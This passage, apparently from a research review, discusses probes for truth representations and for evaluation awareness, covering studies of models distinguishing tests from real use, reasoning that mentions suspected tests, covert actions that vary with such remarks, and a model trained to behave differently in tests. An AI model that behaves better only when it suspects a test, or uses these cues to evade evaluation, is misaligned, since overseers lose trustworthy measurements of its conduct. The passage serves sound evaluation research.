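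Separating truth from what the model takes to be true requires statements that the model gets wrong. If the direction still marks the church as the tallest building after the hotel opens, it follows the model's stored information rather than the facts about the town. This is consistent with the model representing the statement as true, since a representation can be wrong, but it counts against saying that the model reliably *encodes* truth, because the model's state no longer varies with the facts.

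Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest how such a state might arise. In their training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a model that detects that the first statement in a passage is false can better predict what follows. Their one-layer model first memorised facts and only later separated true statements from false ones. If large models do the same, the direction marks agreement with what the model has memorised, and the model would encode as true an error that most of its training text repeats.

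A probe that can only label statements "true" or "false" also labels statements about which the model has learned nothing. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore proposes a probe with more than two labels.

### Telling tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked language models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model had an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues repeated the task with 37 openly available models, using only chat conversations (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026). Twenty-four did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, and the paper gives the human score as 0.819.

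These results show what models can do when asked to make the distinction, but not that they make it unasked or rely on anything beyond layout. Layout is a possible cue because test questions often come with lettered options, while real users tend to write in ordinary sentences.

Devbunova applied the decorrelation test to this difference. She had another model rewrite real users' requests as test-style questions. For tests that looked like casual conversation, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a test of conversational reasoning. She then trained two probes on a Llama model's activity, one with ordinary test questions and real requests, and the other with all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

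| Prompts | Probe trained on two kinds | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real requests as users wrote them | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first probe had learned to detect the format. Devbunova concludes that the second had learned the context, but that conclusion seems too strong. The opening line of a dialogue, without the test question that goes with it, gives little sign of a test. A probe that classifies every such line as a test has probably learned to recognise the collection these lines came from. Devbunova does say that these lines only approximate casual tests.

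Nayan and colleagues asked their models to classify the four kinds of prompt. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well on chats fell to about chance. But the models' internal activity seemed more stable. On another set of questions, rewording cut one model's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers infer that the internal signal doesn't depend on format.

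Noël (2026) gives a reason for doubt in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. In that set of questions, the "test" items are artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, and the "real use" items are requests from users. Rewording the items may leave this difference in subject matter intact. Noël found that a direction with no information about testing could reproduce much of the published scores.

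Noël also varied the sentences that researchers use to build the direction, such as an announcement that the model is talking to a real user. He compared four models of different sizes. With one choice of wording, larger models had higher scores (a correlation of 0.94), and with another they had lower ones (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the scores. He says this is a criticism of the measurement and doesn't show that models fail to represent being tested.

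### When a model mentions the test

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning sometimes mentions a test that nobody has told them about. The best-known figures come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025). During an experimental OpenAI training run for capabilities, with no safety training, the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In two other models, training against covert behaviour raised the rate from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent.

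Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that the rate still rose even though the researchers had removed the examples whose reasoning mentioned a test at an early stage of the training against covert behaviour.

*SayDo* (2026) gives newer figures for models that control simulated robots. When the task was hazardous and the reasoning was visible, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of episodes in which the model went on to control the robot. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the figures don't show a trend since 2025. That model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it mentioned a test and in 39 per cent of the others. Mentioning a test may have made it more careful, but an obvious hazard could also have prompted both the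 mention and the caution.

The study by Apollo Research and OpenAI has better evidence of an effect. Inserting or deleting remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" in a model's reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions. Such a remark seems to meet Harding's three criteria for representation, since it carries some information about whether there is a test, the model uses it, and it can be false. It doesn't follow that a model needs such a remark to be sensitive to tests, any more than the shop assistant needs the thought "this is a forgery" to sort banknotes.

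### Signals that models don't mention

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts to look for a sensitivity that models don't put into words. One prompt in each pair said, for instance, that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the direction separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of awareness. The responses that did show awareness were not reliably the ones with the strongest internal signal, and the correlation was below 0.19 in every model.

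Pushing the activity towards the "evaluator" side made three of the models talk about being tested more often, which shows that the direction can affect what a model writes. But the researchers built the direction from sentences about evaluators, so adding it may simply make a model more likely to write about that subject.

Nayan and colleagues altered the activity of a Llama model at three layers and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, a behaviour that doesn't involve talking about tests. Pushing the activity in the "test" direction made the model comply more often, by up to 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "real use" made it safer. Random directions had no such effect. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behave better when they detect a test. Perhaps the direction has more to do with whether a situation is real, and the model treats an unreal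 request as harmless. In a separate experiment, another model refused 16.5 per cent of requests presented as real and 10.7 per cent of the same requests presented as hypothetical.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of this kind across the 37 models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise suggests that "evaluation awareness" covers several partly related phenomena. But a comparison between models can't show how a single model works. Two measures could depend on the same state in every model and still be uncorrelated if the models differ in how they use that state.

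### Being tested, or looking artificial?

A model that responds to lettered options and tidy wording may represent nothing about tests. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends measuring the effect of such cues with pairs of prompts that have the same content but differ in how test-like they look. We also need to keep the appearance fixed and change what the model has reason to conclude about whether it is being tested.

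For example, we could tell one copy of a model at the start of a conversation that all of this month's tests mention a lighthouse, and tell a second copy that they all mention a windmill. We then give each copy two equally untidy messages, one from someone who wants to paint a lighthouse and one from someone who wants to paint a windmill. Neither the announcement nor the message alone shows which conversations are tests. A detector for artificial-looking prompts should therefore respond the same way to all four combinations, but a state that represents being tested should be stronger in the two where the announcement and the message match.

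The next step would be to move that state from a matching conversation into one that doesn't match. If the model then answers that it is being tested, takes fewer covert actions and expects a researcher to read its reply, we have good reason to say that the state represents being tested. That representation would be false whenever a real customer happened to want a lighthouse painted. If only the answer to "Is this a test?" changes, the state may just control that answer.

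Devbunova reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests and found a direction whose removal suppressed the difference. A network can therefore have an internal state that links signs of a test to behaviour. But the researchers trained the model to behave this way, so the result leaves open whether ordinary training produces such a state.

Identical inputs have identical effects on a model, so someone who wants to test it without its noticing can replay a real user's request exactly. The model's first reply then can't depend on whether it is being tested. If the model goes on to use tools or ask questions, the tester also has to make sure that the results and answers it receives match real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the institute's tests with records of its staff using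 a model for coding. But it notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that probably nobody gives to models yet. For those tasks there are no real requests to replay, so a model that guesses it is being tested will usually be right, however natural the prompt looks.
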